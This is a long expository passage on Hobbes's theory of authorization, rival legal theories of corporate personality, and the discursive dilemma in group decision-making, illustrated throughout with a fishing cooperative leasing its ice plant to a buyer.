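Hobbes supports his view of fear with the example of a man who throws his goods into the sea to keep his ship from sinking. The man acts freely, since he could have kept the goods and taken the risk. But nobody threatened him to get his cargo. Enforcing a promise made to a pirate, unlike one made to a rescuer, rewards a threat. Hobbes recognizes that people fear different parties in the two kinds of founding, but denies that this affects whether either is valid. His position is easier to accept where there is no court to tell pirates from rescuers than in a country that has one.

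A more basic objection is that hardly anyone has ever made such a covenant. In chapter 20 Hobbes responds to a related challenge, which he calls "the greatest objection", about where and when subjects have ever acknowledged so absolute a power. He answers that practice proves nothing, since even if people everywhere built their houses on sand, it would not follow that they ought to. He thinks making a commonwealth last depends on rules, as arithmetic and geometry do, and not on practice alone, as tennis does.

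The same reply would deal with the missing covenants if Hobbes were saying only what people ought to agree to. But in chapter 21 he says that no man has an obligation "which ariseth not from some act of his own", so he has to identify an act by each subject. Attending an assembly or submitting to a conqueror may qualify. His treatment of children is much weaker. He says an infant owes obedience to whoever keeps it alive, because everyone "is supposed to promise" obedience to a person with the power to save or destroy him, but the infant has done nothing that resembles promising.

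Fleming gives up the claim that everyone consented. He holds that a government is authorized if a substantial number of its subjects accept it as legitimate. He sets this standard low deliberately, and thinks Argentina's last military regime probably met it, so that its atrocities count as Argentina's and the country must answer for them. The drawback is that people bear burdens they did nothing to bring about. Fleming's example is young Greeks who are worse off because of debts run up by governments that earlier generations elected.

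The cooperative can avoid most of this trouble because each member presumably applied to join, and an agent could ask to see the membership register.

### What a subject may still refuse

Even an unlimited grant leaves each subject some liberty to disobey. According to chapter 21, a subject may refuse a command to kill or wound himself, go without food or medicine, or let attackers harm him. He need not confess to a crime without an assurance of pardon. Subjects keep these liberties because no covenant can transfer the right to defend one's own body.

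Hobbes also distinguishes authorizing an act from promising to do it. He writes that it is one thing to say "kill me, or my fellow, if you please" and another to say "I will kill myself, or my fellow". A member who authorizes the chair to sell her boat agrees to accept the sale as her own act, but that doesn't commit her to sailing the boat to the buyer's harbour.

When the words of the grant do not settle whether a subject must carry out a dangerous order, Hobbes lets the subject refuse unless refusing would defeat the purpose for which people set up the sovereign. A man called up to fight can therefore often send a capable substitute, and Hobbes makes allowance for the timid. But a volunteer has no such excuse, and everyone able to bear arms must help when the state's survival requires it.

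Two people can thus be in conflict without either doing wrong. A sovereign who orders a man's execution does him no injury, and the man commits no injustice by fighting back. Rebels who all face death may band together to defend their lives, until the sovereign offers them a pardon.

For Hobbes, the duty to obey lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect his subjects. This makes the unlimited grant of authority less absolute than it first appears, because someone has to judge whether the protection has failed, and a subject in danger can hardly leave that judgment to the sovereign who is failing to protect him. Hobbes wanted the covenant to stop people from acting on their private judgments about their own safety, but here he seems to allow at least one such judgment.

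### What kind of person is the state?

Hobbes defines the state as "one person" but never says plainly what kind of person it is. Skinner argues that the person created when the multitude unites is the state, not the sovereign, who only represents it. When a sovereign makes a law, the law is the state's act.

Skinner calls the state a "purely artificial person". It can act only through a representative, which it cannot appoint itself, so the members of the multitude must do so. He thinks they have the standing to appoint one because their union created the state, much as a mother in Hobbes's state of nature has dominion over her infant.

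In *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000), Runciman replied that the state is a person by fiction, a view Skinner later accepted. Fleming agrees about the fiction in *The two faces of personhood* (2021), but starts from Hobbes's use of "person" for both the representative and the represented. Fleming argues that the state is a person only in the second sense, like a character in a play, with the sovereign as the actor. Fleming thinks that if anything in Hobbes resembles a modern corporate agent, it is the representative assembly.

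Jerónimo Rilla objects that if the state has no will of its own, the sovereign has nothing to misrepresent. Fleming answers that an overseer can represent a bridge badly, and a bridge has no will either. Likewise, an actor can play Robin Hood badly even though Robin Hood has no wishes except those his performers give him. The audience helps decide whether the performance is plausible.

The character explains how obligations last. Fleming points out that a treaty binding only the government that signed it, or only the citizens of the day, would lapse when they were replaced. He therefore describes representation as a triangle in which subjects authorize the representatives, the representatives act for the state, and the state protects and taxes its subjects.

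It is harder to explain how the state first becomes a person. Hobbes holds that a bridge can have a representative only where a state already exists. If the state were also a person by fiction, a state would have to exist before anyone could appoint its sovereign. Johan Olsthoorn's *Leviathan Inc* (2021) also rejects the view that Hobbes's commonwealth comes into being through representation by fiction.

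On a rival reading, the state is closer to a natural person than to a bridge. Subjects can act for themselves, and in the covenant each of them lets the sovereign act in his place. The state is just the set of these relationships between subjects and sovereign, and the sovereign has no further character to play. On this reading, subjects own what the sovereign does because he does it in their names. Skinner and Fleming have to explain why subjects should own acts done in the name of something else.

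Hobbes's wording supports both readings. He calls the sovereign "the absolute representative of all the subjects", but he also says the sovereign carries one person, in the singular. The direct reading seems better at explaining how a state begins, and Fleming's at explaining how it continues.

The difference would matter if the cooperative locked the buyer out of the ice plant in the sixth year of the lease, after 80 of the original members had retired and 80 new ones had joined. On the direct reading, the buyer would have a claim against the people who authorized the lease, and it is hard to see why the newcomers would owe anything. On Fleming's reading, the claim would be against the cooperative, and the newcomers would share the cost because they now belong to it.

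## Whether the group is a party in its own right: theories of corporate personality

A buyer locked out of the ice plant in the sixth year would much rather sue the cooperative than track down 80 retired fishermen, but can sue it only if the cooperative is itself a party to the lease.

Lawyers have long argued about what such a party could be. Avi-Yonah (2005), in *The Cyclical Transformations of the Corporate Form*, finds three theories of the corporation recurring over two thousand years: it is an artificial creature of the state, a real entity, or simply its members. The first theory combines two claims, that a corporation is a fiction and that only the state can create one. These are worth separating because a person can believe either without the other.

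### A ward and its guardian

According to the fiction theory, a corporation is a person only because the law treats it as one. The English legal historian Frederic William Maitland traces the theory's history in his introduction to Gierke's *Political Theories of the Middle Age* (1900). The phrase *persona ficta*, "fictitious person", apparently goes back to Sinibald Fieschi, a lawyer who became Pope Innocent IV in 1243. Church lawyers of his time were thinking mainly of bodies such as cathedral chapters, the clergy who run a cathedral. Innocent reasoned that a chapter could not sin or commit a civil wrong, and that it should not be excommunicated. The clergy gained little from this because each of them could still be excommunicated individually, as the American philosopher John Dewey points out in *The Historic Background of Corporate Legal Personality* (1926).

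In the nineteenth century the German jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny argued that a corporation is a fictitious person that can own property but cannot know, intend or do anything. It cannot appoint an agent, because that would be an act. To explain how it could still do business, Savigny compared it to a child or a lunatic, whose guardian gets his powers from the law. Maitland reports that the theory was mocked for filling the legal world with "hopeless idiots" and their state-appointed curators.

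On this theory the cooperative is a fictitious person that owns the ice plant, and the board is the cooperative's guardian. Strictly speaking, the owner never consents to the lease. The members do not own the plant, and the cooperative has no mind with which to consent, so the board must consent on its behalf. The board's consent binds the cooperative as long as the board keeps within its legal powers. Hobbes's bridge was in much the same position, since its overseer's authority also came from someone else.

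Savigny's theory helps the buyer in the sixth year, because his corporation stays the same person however many members leave, and can even outlive the last of them. It is less helpful if the chair lied about the condition of the compressors. Savigny's corporation has no mind and so cannot deceive anyone, so he would allow a claim against the chair, but against the cooperative only to recover what it had gained. He did not object to corporate liability without fault, and Petrin (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Theory of the Firm*, notes that he helped to draft a Prussian statute that imposed it on railway companies.

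### The state's permission

The concession theory explains where a corporation's power comes from but leaves open what a corporation is. The Roman jurist Gaius, in a passage that Avi-Yonah quotes, wrote that people could not form corporate bodies at will. The state had permitted only a few, including the bakers' association in Rome and the partnerships that ran salt works. Those bodies could hold common property and act through "an attorney or syndic".

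Dewey gives this theory a different origin from Innocent's. He traces it to the rise of national states, which saw guilds and religious congregations as rivals and insisted that any power such groups had must come from the state. Someone who holds the theory can think that a guild is fully real, provided its legal powers all come from the state.

An AI agent that accepted the concession theory would first check the statutes and the register. Under this theory, the board can lease out the ice plant because the law gives the boards of registered cooperatives that power, and neither the board nor the members can add to it. The terms of the grant determine whether the board is the members' agent or something else. If the cooperative had never registered, there would be no corporate party to the lease even if all 300 members voted for it, although they might be able to sign as 300 co-owners.

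English history makes the concession theory look a bit too strict. Maitland lists groups that flourished without a charter because trustees held their property, among them Lincoln's Inn (a society of barristers), the Stock Exchange and the Lloyd's insurance market, which incorporated only in 1871. They must have looked very much like corporations to anyone who dealt with them. A defender of the theory can answer that courts had to enforce the trusts, so the groups still depended on the state. That is true, but homeowners also depend on courts to protect their property, so this kind of dependence doesn't show that the state created the groups.

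### A body with organs

Otto von Gierke, the German legal historian whom Maitland was translating, rejected the view of the group as a helpless ward. In Maitland's summary, Gierke thought that a German fellowship, such as a town or guild, was "a living organism and a real person" with a will of its own. According to Petrin, Gierke and his followers accepted that a group gets its legal personality through an act of the state, but thought the law was recognizing something that already existed.

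Such a group acts through its organs, "as a man wills and acts by brain, mouth and hand". An agent is a second party, whom somebody has to appoint and whose acts somebody else has to own, whereas an organ is part of the person who is acting. It needs no authorization, just as a woman does not have to authorize her mouth to say yes. So on Gierke's view, if the board votes for the lease, the cooperative itself has consented, and there is no need to look for an author behind the board. It is also the cooperative that owes the buyer access in the sixth year, whoever its members are by then.

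Gierke treated wrongs in the same way. Petrin explains that a group was liable for torts and crimes that its organs committed in their official capacity, and that the individuals remained liable too. Organs were generally senior people, so a lie about the compressors would count as the cooperative's if the chair told it while negotiating the lease, but not if a mechanic at the plant did.

The comparison with a body has an obvious weakness because a chair, unlike a mouth, can exceed its powers. Gierke therefore needs rules for deciding when the chair is speaking as the cooperative's mouth and when as a private person. Those rules would have to come from the articles or the law, which a careful buyer would have checked anyway.

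Maitland introduced Gierke's theory to English readers with sympathy and some caution. In *State, Trust and Corporation*, he describes the issue as whether an organized group has a will "really distinct from the several wills of its members". He thought that English lawyers' long-standing practice of calling a single parish parson a corporation, which looks like personifying an office, inclined them towards the fiction theory.

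### Nothing but the members

On the aggregate view, a group is not a separate party from its members. Maitland calls this the "Bracket Theory" because the cooperative's name works like brackets in algebra. A lawyer can remove them and describe the cooperative as 300 people with contracts between them.

Some economists hold a similar view of the firm. In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling described it as a "nexus of contracts", a legal fiction with which everyone involved makes a separate agreement. If each of the 300 members contracts with "the cooperative", they need only 300 agreements, instead of the 44,850 they would make with each other as founders of Hobbes's state. Gindis (2009), in *From Fictions and Aggregates to Real Entities*, objects that a mere word can hardly be the other party to a contract. Jensen and Meckling would say that real people sign in the firm's name, but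 the buyer still needs to know whom those people are signing for.

On the aggregate theory, the members themselves are the party. They own the plant together, each consents by accepting articles under which the board may lease it, and the board is their agent in the ordinary sense. The board's power comes from the members' own rights, so it has only the power they gave it. This limit is an advantage of the theory when a board wants to dispose of something that belongs to members individually, such as their catch shares.

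A problem arises when the membership changes. The economist Armen Alchian wrote that "it is not silly" to treat a new stockholder's arrival as the creation of a new firm. By that standard, the buyer's landlord ceased to exist when the first newcomer joined. The members could avoid this by adopting an article that requires each newcomer to take over a share of existing obligations.

Maitland doubted that groups work as the aggregate view describes. He imagined a German critic asking whether the members of an English club transfer a share of the club-house and its furniture to every new member they elect. If they do not, the aggregate view has yet to explain how the members own that property.

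### Does the choice of theory decide anything?

On all four theories, a board that kept within its powers has given the buyer a valid lease. This fits Dewey's argument that "person" in law means roughly what the law makes it mean, a unit that has rights and duties, and that lawyers are wrong to try to settle beforehand what a person really is. Calling a corporation a person does not imply that it has the properties of a human being, just as calling a wine "dry" does not imply that it has the properties of dry solids.

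Dewey preferred to define a legal person by its effects. Giving a tree legal duties would not change how it behaves, whereas a company behaves differently depending on which duties it has. For him, this difference was enough to explain why companies can be legal persons and trees are not.

His main evidence is that people have used each theory for opposite purposes. Some ascribed real personality to trade unions to make them liable, and others ascribed it to groups to defend them against outside control. People denied that unions were persons both to obstruct collective bargaining and to protect union funds from lawsuits. The English political theorist Ernest Barker insisted that the state is a person and the French jurist Léon Duguit that it is not, yet both were trying to make it legally answerable for what its officials do.

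A famous English case of the 1890s points the same way. A Mr Salomon sold his business to a company consisting of himself, his wife and five children. When it failed, he claimed its assets as a secured creditor, which left nothing for the unsecured creditors. Two courts found against him, but the House of Lords held that the company existed in its own right. Maitland's editors quote P. W. Duff, a scholar of Roman law, who thought the case "can be reconciled with any theory but is authority for none", though the ruling sounds like a victory for Gierke.

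The differences over the lease mostly support Dewey's view. Savigny and Gierke disagree about the chair's lie, but someone who holds the fiction theory need not agree with Savigny. As the lawyer Arthur Machen observed, anyone who can imagine that a corporation is a person can also imagine that it has a mind. Similarly, an aggregate theorist can add a clause to the articles that keeps the lease in force when members change. In both cases, one extra rule removes the difference between the theories.

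Where no rule covers the case, though, a theory can give the judge a starting point. *Great Debates in Company Law*, a German study covering several countries, finds that the dispute has recently revived and that courts still draw on its arguments. Petrin thinks that this influence leads to flawed outcomes and that judges should ask what economic and social functions companies serve. Dewey complained about the same influence.

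Dewey's definition of a person was not meant to explain what a group's agreement consists in, and this limit matters more to the buyer's agent. The law determines who has to perform a contract, and sometimes, as under the British statute on cooperatives, it binds a group that never agreed under its own rules. That is often all a lawyer needs to know, but an agent that cares whether the cooperative agreed also needs to know what counts as the group's agreement.

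### An entity made of routines

Micheler and Chim (2025), in *Real Entity Theory Without Metaphysics*, try to keep what was right in Gierke's theory without treating the group as a living organism. They distinguish an organization, which is a social fact, from a company, which is a legal form that organizations use. An organization has routines, procedures and a shared culture that outlast the people in it, because newcomers learn them and teach them to the next arrivals.

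Micheler and Chim draw their evidence largely from sociology and economics. A study of 53 semiconductor firms found that the strategies their founders had chosen tended to persist. Diane Vaughan traced the loss of the space shuttle Challenger to a culture at NASA in which people had come to accept signs of danger as normal. Micheler and Chim conclude that organizations are real in their consequences, because they cause behaviour that would not otherwise occur. If 80 members of the cooperative leave and 80 join, it will probably go on sharing out ice and calling meetings much as before.

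Micheler and Chim answer two critics. One, the American corporate lawyer Stephen Bainbridge, argues that calling corporations real entities treats an abstraction as a material thing, and that "corporations do not do things, people do". Micheler and Chim agree that only human beings act, but reply that people act differently inside organizations. They also share his objection to the old metaphors, because directors do not control their staff as a brain controls fingers.

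Susan Watson objects that registration creates a company, rather than recognizing a group that already existed. A shelf company, which has been registered but never used, is fully a legal person with no working organization behind it. Micheler and Chim accept this, but argue that company law developed to serve organizations, even though people also use companies for other things. They point out that the law requires a company to have a shareholder and a director, and treats these as separate roles even when one person fills both. Someone who only wanted to hold assets could use a trust, which requires neither.

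This seems to explain well why company law looks as it does, but it explains consent less well. Languages and traffic jams also change people's behaviour, yet they cannot agree to anything. The cooperative could consent to a lease only if it were able to reach a decision, and theorists of group agents try to explain how a group can do that. Micheler and Chim also say that their theory does not determine how much influence shareholders or anyone else should have, so the buyer cannot use it to work out whether the lease needed a vote of the members.

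English law lets a company's shareholders override its formal procedures if they all agree, however informally. Micheler and Chim take this as a sign that the law respects organizational reality. But an aggregate theorist could cite the same rule as evidence that the courts disregarded the entity and deferred to its members.

### On whose authority does a company act?

Hobbes held shares in the Virginia Company in the 1620s. In chapter 22 of *Leviathan* he says that merchants incorporate to get a double monopoly, as the only buyers and the only sellers of their goods. Such a body exists by the sovereign's authority. Whatever its representative does within the limits of the sovereign's letters is "the act of the sovereign", so Hobbes concludes that every member is the author of that act.

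Recent interpreters Rutger Claassen, Fleming and Kubala read Hobbes as holding a concession theory of corporations. On Claassen's reading, the citizens authorize the sovereign and the sovereign authorizes the company through letters patent, so all the citizens own what the company does. Fleming describes Hobbes's corporations as "extensions of the state".

On a rival reading, the shareholders authorize what the company's managers do, and the state only gives them permission to set the company up. The letters define how far a representative's power extends, but the merchants choose the representative when they "bind themselves up in one corporation". Hobbes thinks their best representative is an assembly open to everyone who has put in money. In a modern company, the shareholders in general meeting would authorize the directors, who would authorize the managers.

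If Skinner is right that authorizing someone means giving up the right in question, authors never keep control over how that right is used. The fact that shareholders in a modern company do not own its assets and cannot direct its board from day to day would then be no evidence that they are not authors, though many writers conclude from it that the directors are not acting for them.

Hobbes's English text supports Claassen's reading of Hobbes, because it makes the members authors through the sovereign, which makes every other citizen an author too. This route would also exclude a foreign shareholder, who never authorized the sovereign. The Latin version supports the other side, because in it the representative's acts belong to everyone "of those who compose the body".

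The shareholder reading seems more plausible as an account of companies. Permitting people to form a company need not make the state the author of what the company buys, just as giving someone a driving licence does not make the state the author of that person's journeys.

The dispute matters because, for Hobbes, whoever authorizes an act is responsible for it. If a company acts on the state's authority, the public is ultimately responsible for what it does. Claassen therefore holds that companies have a public purpose, which commercial ones serve by increasing society's wealth, and he criticizes them when they exploit market failures for private gain. If a company acts on its shareholders' authority, the shareholders are responsible and have a duty to watch what the directors do in their name.

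Defenders of the shareholder reading object to the alternatives because, if directors act only for the company and the company can act only through its directors, nobody seems to be responsible in the end. Gierke would reply that the company is responsible, because he thought that a company could itself do wrong. So the objection should persuade only people who already doubt that a company has a will of its own.

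Answering for an act also differs from being to blame for it. Fleming points out that people can own an action through a representative, but that blame requires intent, which a representative cannot pass on. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, BP paid an estimated $61.6 billion in related costs between 2010 and 2016. Because the company paid, the loss fell on its shareholders whether or not they were at fault, including those who had bought their shares after the accident.

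The cooperative's newcomers would be in a similar position if the general meeting voted to lock the buyer out and paid compensation from the common fund. In *De Cive*, Hobbes says that when an assembly decides something contrary to natural law, only those who voted for it are offenders. Breaking the lease would be contrary to natural law, so a newcomer who voted to honour it would not be an offender but would still bear part of the cost of the compensation.

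## How a group reaches a view of its own: voting, the discursive dilemma and group agency

A cooperative can agree to a lease only if it can reach a decision, and its board makes most decisions by voting. But the same seven directors, without changing their minds, can accept or reject the buyer's lease depending on which question the chair puts to them.

### One board, two answers

Suppose the directors agree that the cooperative should lease out the ice plant if and only if the price is fair and the buyer is reliable. Three think both conditions hold. Two think the price is fair but do not trust the buyer, and two trust the buyer but think the price is too low.

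| Directors | Is the price fair? | Is the buyer reliable? | Should we grant the lease? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two | Yes | No | No |
| Two | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes, 5 to 2 | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 4 to 3 |

The board's answers are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. A majority accepts each condition for the lease, but a majority also rejects the lease. This happens because the five directors who accept one condition are not the same five who accept the other, and only three accept both. Hobbes's method of cancelling noes against yeses does not help, since it gives the board a clear answer to each question and the three answers still conflict.

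The chair can get a consistent result in two ways. Under a *premise-based procedure*, the board votes on the two conditions and accepts whatever follows, so it grants the lease. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, it votes only on the lease and refuses it.

When a board refuses in this way, it has no agreed reason for refusing. Either a higher price or a convincing guarantee could win over two directors and get the lease approved 5 to 2, but the buyer could not learn that from the vote on the lease alone.

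The conflict also arises when either of two reasons would be enough. Suppose three directors would grant the lease only because the cooperative needs cash, three only because the plant is idle, and one sees no reason to grant it. The directors reject each reason 4 to 3, yet six of the seven want the lease.

### From the courtroom to a general problem

In *Unpacking the Court*, the American legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (1986) complained that theories of adjudication ignored that appeal judges decide in groups. They later discussed a court of three judges who must find a defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it. One judge finds a valid contract but no breach, another finds a breach but no valid contract, and the third finds both. The defendant loses if the judges vote on each issue separately but wins if they vote directly on liability. Lawyers call this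 the *doctrinal paradox*.

Kornhauser and Sager's *The One and the Many* (1993) proposes that judges facing the paradox take a "metavote" on which method to use. The judges would first discuss questions such as whether the outcome or the reasons for it matter more, and how serious the consequences are.

A metavote would help the cooperative less if the directors had already revealed their opinions, because the four who oppose the lease could choose the conclusion-based procedure to get the refusal they wanted. It works better if the directors choose a method before they know whom it will favour, or can at least consider the method apart from the result.

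The philosophers List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, showed that the problem, which they call the *discursive dilemma*, extends to any group that has to answer connected questions. In one example, three workers who own a company consider giving up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree to do so if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker rejects a different condition, so every condition passes 2 to 1 although all three workers oppose the sacrifice.

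The questions can come up at different meetings. List and Pettit imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, when it considers whether to cut other spending, its earlier votes already bear on the answer. Likewise, a board that approved the buyer's price in spring and record in summer may find in autumn that it has practically granted a lease most directors oppose.

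### Why no voting rule avoids it

List and Pettit proved that no rule for combining opinions, whether majority voting or any other, can solve the problem while meeting some fairly modest conditions.

Let P mean "the price is fair" and Q mean "the buyer is reliable". P∧Q means that both are true, which for this board amounts to approving the lease, and ¬(P∧Q) means that at least one is false. Each member i accepts a set of propositions, Φᵢ. A rule F maps the n members' sets to one set, Φ, for the group.

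The group's set should be as orderly as a rational person's. List and Pettit assume that every member's set has these three properties, and they ask for the same in Φ:

- *Completeness*: for every proposition on the agenda, Φ contains either it or its negation.
- *Consistency*: Φ never contains both.
- *Deductive closure*: if the propositions in Φ imply another proposition on the agenda, Φ contains that one too.

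They also place three conditions on the rule:

- *Universal domain*: F works for every possible combination of orderly individual sets.
- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference which member holds which set. In symbols, F(Φ₁, …, Φₙ) = F(Φσ(1), …, Φσ(n)) for any reordering σ of the members.
- *Systematicity*: whether the group accepts a proposition depends only on which members accept that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. In symbols, there is a single function f such that Φ contains φ exactly when f(δ₁(φ), …, δₙ(φ)) = 1, where δᵢ(φ) is 1 if member i accepts φ and 0 if not.

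The theorem is that no F can satisfy all six requirements for a group of two or more people whose agenda includes P, Q, P∧Q and ¬(P∧Q).

The proof starts from anonymity and systematicity, which together mean that only the number of supporters counts. If two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must therefore accept both or neither. Universal domain allows any pattern of opinion, so suppose that three of the seven directors accept both P and Q, one accepts only P, one accepts only Q and two accept neither. P, Q and ¬(P∧Q) then have four supporters each, so the board must accept all three or none.

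If the group accepts P, Q and ¬(P∧Q), its views are inconsistent, because P and Q together imply P∧Q. If it accepts none of the three, completeness requires it to accept P∧Q, because it has not accepted ¬(P∧Q). But P∧Q implies P, which it has not accepted.

The clash is simpler when the board has an even number of members. If one of the two directors who accept neither proposition leaves, three directors support P∧Q and three support ¬(P∧Q). The board must then accept both, which is inconsistent, or neither, which is incomplete.

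The proof never mentions majorities, so it rules out a two-thirds rule or a unanimity rule just as firmly.

### What a group can give up

A group that wants to avoid the dilemma has to drop at least one of the six requirements, and each choice costs something.

A group can do without universal domain if its members' opinions fall into a suitable pattern. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List 2002) describes one such pattern, unidimensional alignment, in which the members can be lined up so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If the number of members is odd, majority voting then reproduces the opinions of the middle member, which are consistent.

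The board in the table cannot form such a line, but it could if the two directors who object only to the price also came to distrust the buyer. The director in the middle would then be one who thinks the price fair and the buyer unreliable, and the majority would agree with that director on both points and refuse the lease.

Discussion might produce this sort of alignment, but a group can't count on it. According to *Eliminating Group Agency* (Moen, 2021), List and Pettit themselves doubt in *Group Agency* (2011) that even expert panels would reliably achieve it.

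Asking more people does not reliably prevent the paradox either. In *Complex Collective Decisions and the Probability of Collective Inconsistencies*, List shows that as a group grows, the probability of the paradox can approach one or zero, depending on how opinions are distributed. A vote of all 300 members could therefore be less consistent than a vote of the board.

Dropping anonymity means giving some people more say than others. If the chair's opinions always counted as the board's, the board would be as consistent as the chair. A milder version lets the chair decide only when the board's votes contradict one another, perhaps with a right of appeal. List and Pettit think many corporate bodies implicitly give their directors this kind of power. The group loses equality among its members and whatever the others know that the chair does not.

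Dropping systematicity means treating some questions as more basic than others, as the premise-based procedure does. List and Pettit prefer this solution in *Group Agency*, and it seems reasonable for the lease, since the directors already agree that price and reliability are the conditions. But they point out that there is no independent way to tell which propositions are premises. A director who is certain that the lease is a bad idea may reason backwards to the conclusion that the buyer cannot be reliable.

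Another rule without systematicity picks the consistent set of answers that overrules the fewest individual answers. The seven directors gave 21 answers. Granting the lease on the ground that both conditions hold overrules eight of them. Refusing it because only one condition fails overrules ten, and refusing it because both fail overrules thirteen. Under this rule, the directors therefore grant the lease.

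A group can also require more than a simple majority, which may leave some questions unanswered. With three questions, a threshold above two-thirds guarantees consistency. On a board of seven, that means five votes, so at most two directors can dissent from any accepted answer, and at most six can dissent from one or more of any three. At least one director must therefore agree with all three answers, and because that director's opinions are consistent, the group's answers are too.

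The board in the table would accept both conditions under this rule and reach no answer on the lease, which has three votes for it and four against. If the board also accepted whatever its answers implied, it would grant the lease even though only three members support it. A stricter threshold avoids this result but leaves more questions undecided. List and Pettit expect a unanimity rule to leave most groups in "suspended animation".

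Giving up consistency or deductive closure is the least attractive choice. The board would tell the buyer that both conditions for the lease hold but that it refuses the lease, which would leave everyone unsure what the board would do next.

### Groups with views that their members reject

The premise-based procedure can commit a group to a view that most or all of its members reject. List explains whose view that is in *Three kinds of collective attitudes* by distinguishing three things people may mean when they say what a group thinks.

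An *aggregate attitude* is a summary of individual opinions, such as the result of a survey of the 300 members. Because the summary depends on the method of counting, the political scientist William Riker argued that there is no "will of the people" apart from a voting procedure. Members share a *common attitude* when each of them holds it, knows that the others hold it, knows that the others know this, and so on. A *corporate attitude* belongs to the group itself as an agent.

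People can easily believe that a group holds a common attitude when it does not. List cites a survey suggesting that in 1968 most white American adults greatly overestimated other whites' support for racial segregation. Similarly, every member of the cooperative might privately dislike the lease but keep quiet because everyone else seems content. The chair could then report in good faith that nobody minds.

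Corporate attitudes require more organization. List and Pettit define an agent as anything that has beliefs about its surroundings, has goals, and can act on those goals in light of its beliefs. A group agent is a set of people organized so that the group meets these conditions through its members' contributions. The definition does not require consciousness. A crowd in Times Square does not meet it, but a cooperative that collects information, sets policies and sticks to them probably does.

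The discursive dilemma is central to their argument. A group needs consistent views to act sensibly, and the theorem shows that it cannot always get them by settling each question from its members' views on that question. Its answer on the lease may instead have to come from what the directors think about the price and the buyer. List argues that the members' attitudes and contributions together determine what the group thinks, much as brain states determine mental states, but that there is no simple translation from one to the other.

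Unlike the nineteenth-century real-entity theory, this account doesn't require a group to be a living organism with a will of its own. It also gives the buyer's agent a more useful answer, because it bases the cooperative's view on a procedure that an outsider can examine.

Pettit favours a less mechanical procedure than voting on premises. The directors would take a first vote, see that the answers conflict, and discuss which to change. They might decide that the buyer's record is worse than most had thought. Pettit regards this as the group reasoning about its own views.

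### Joint commitment

In *Modelling collective belief* (1987), the philosopher Margaret Gilbert rejects "summative" accounts, on which a group believes something if most of its members do, and proposes that the members must jointly accept it. In her later formulation, people collectively believe something if and only if they are *jointly committed* to believing it as a body. Her everyday example is "We want to win", when this is not short for "each of us wants to win". She calls people who are committed in this way a *plural subject*.

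In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022), Gilbert argues that people acting together have obligations to one another, and that each needs the others' concurrence to leave early. So if all seven directors openly agree to let "we grant the lease" stand as the board's position, a director who privately dislikes the lease is still party to the joint commitment. She would wrong her colleagues by telling the buyer that the board had not agreed, and she could not cancel the commitment alone.

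This explains better than a voting procedure why the directors would be answerable to one another. It is harder to extend to 300 members, most of whom have expressed no readiness to grant anything. Gilbert's defenders could say that people commit themselves by joining, but they would need to show how much a new member takes on, which was also a difficulty for Hobbes's tacit covenant. List and Pettit's account is easier to apply to large groups. List notes that a state can act on beliefs, held through its intelligence services, about matters most citizens have never thought about.

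List also thinks that social science does not need to posit a new plural subject for every joint action, since ordinary common attitudes can explain how people coordinate. Another objection is that a commitment to act as a body does not look like genuine belief. *Joint Commitment and Collective Belief* responds by suggesting that the members should be jointly committed to the proposition as true. Consent seems less exposed to this objection, since a director can commit the board to a lease without believing that the lease is wise.

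### The sceptics

Moen argues that groups are not agents and that their members' attitudes and strategies explain what the groups do. His main evidence is strategic voting. List and Pettit's argument depends on members voting honestly, but the premise-based procedure often gives members a reason not to.

Four of the seven directors oppose the lease, but the board would grant it if everyone voted honestly on each condition. The two directors who object only to the buyer can prevent this by also voting that the price is unfair. The price condition then fails 4 to 3, so the board refuses the lease. The minutes would show that the board found the price unfair, although five directors think it fair.

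In *Redundant Group Agency*, Moen describes a political party whose members all believe that greenhouse gases cause global warming. Two-thirds of the members vote that the gases do not, because they want the party to oppose climate policies. The members' aims explain the result, but someone who treated the party as an agent would wonder how it could get such a well-supported fact wrong.

Moen goes further and argues that the choice of procedure doesn't matter if members vote strategically. If they care most about the lease, they can get it refused under either procedure. If they care most about the reasons, he thinks both procedures will grant the lease, because members will vote for the conclusion to secure the premises they believe in.

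The second half of this argument seems weaker. If a director thinks the price is fair but the buyer is unreliable, her vote for the lease would help put on record a statement about the price that she thinks is true, but also one about the buyer that she thinks is false.

List and Pettit recognize that members vote strategically, and look for arrangements that make honesty worthwhile. One is to design the vote so that no member can gain by misreporting an opinion, though this works only for some sets of questions. Another is to encourage members to care more about getting the reasons right, perhaps because their colleagues admire it. Moen replies that both solutions require unusually favourable circumstances, and that a theory of real groups should not depend on them.

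A defender of group agents can also point out that strategic directors need to know the procedure before they can decide how to vote, so the procedure still helps to explain the result. Moen could accept this, because individuals make and follow rules. The disagreement is then largely about whether a set of people and rules should be called an "agent". Either way, the buyer's agent would need to know about both the people and the rules.

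Rovane (2014) argues that List and Pettit cannot be realists about group agents and still reserve a special status for human beings as natural persons. In her view, any agent's rational unity, including a human being's, is a product of effort and will. Moen (2023), in *Groups as fictional agents*, considers whether group agency is just a fiction, a question that recalls the older debate about corporations. *Do group agents have free will?* (2023) examines whether groups must have free will for us to hold them responsible for what they do.

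### Which procedure do people prefer?

If people had a settled preference for one procedure, a listener could perhaps assume that a board had used it. The psychologist Jean-François Bonnefon tested for such a preference in *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?* (2007). He asked 1,092 people to imagine seven administrators, the same number as on the cooperative's board, deciding whether to move an employee to a new job. The job required someone both young and trilingual. Four administrators thought the employee was young and four thought she was trilingual, but only two thought she was both.

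Bonnefon described the job to some participants as one that everybody wanted and to others as one that nobody wanted. For half the participants, he also replaced "trilingual" with "experienced in team management", because youth and long experience rarely go together. Participants then said on a five-point scale whether they preferred a vote on each criterion or on the whole profile.

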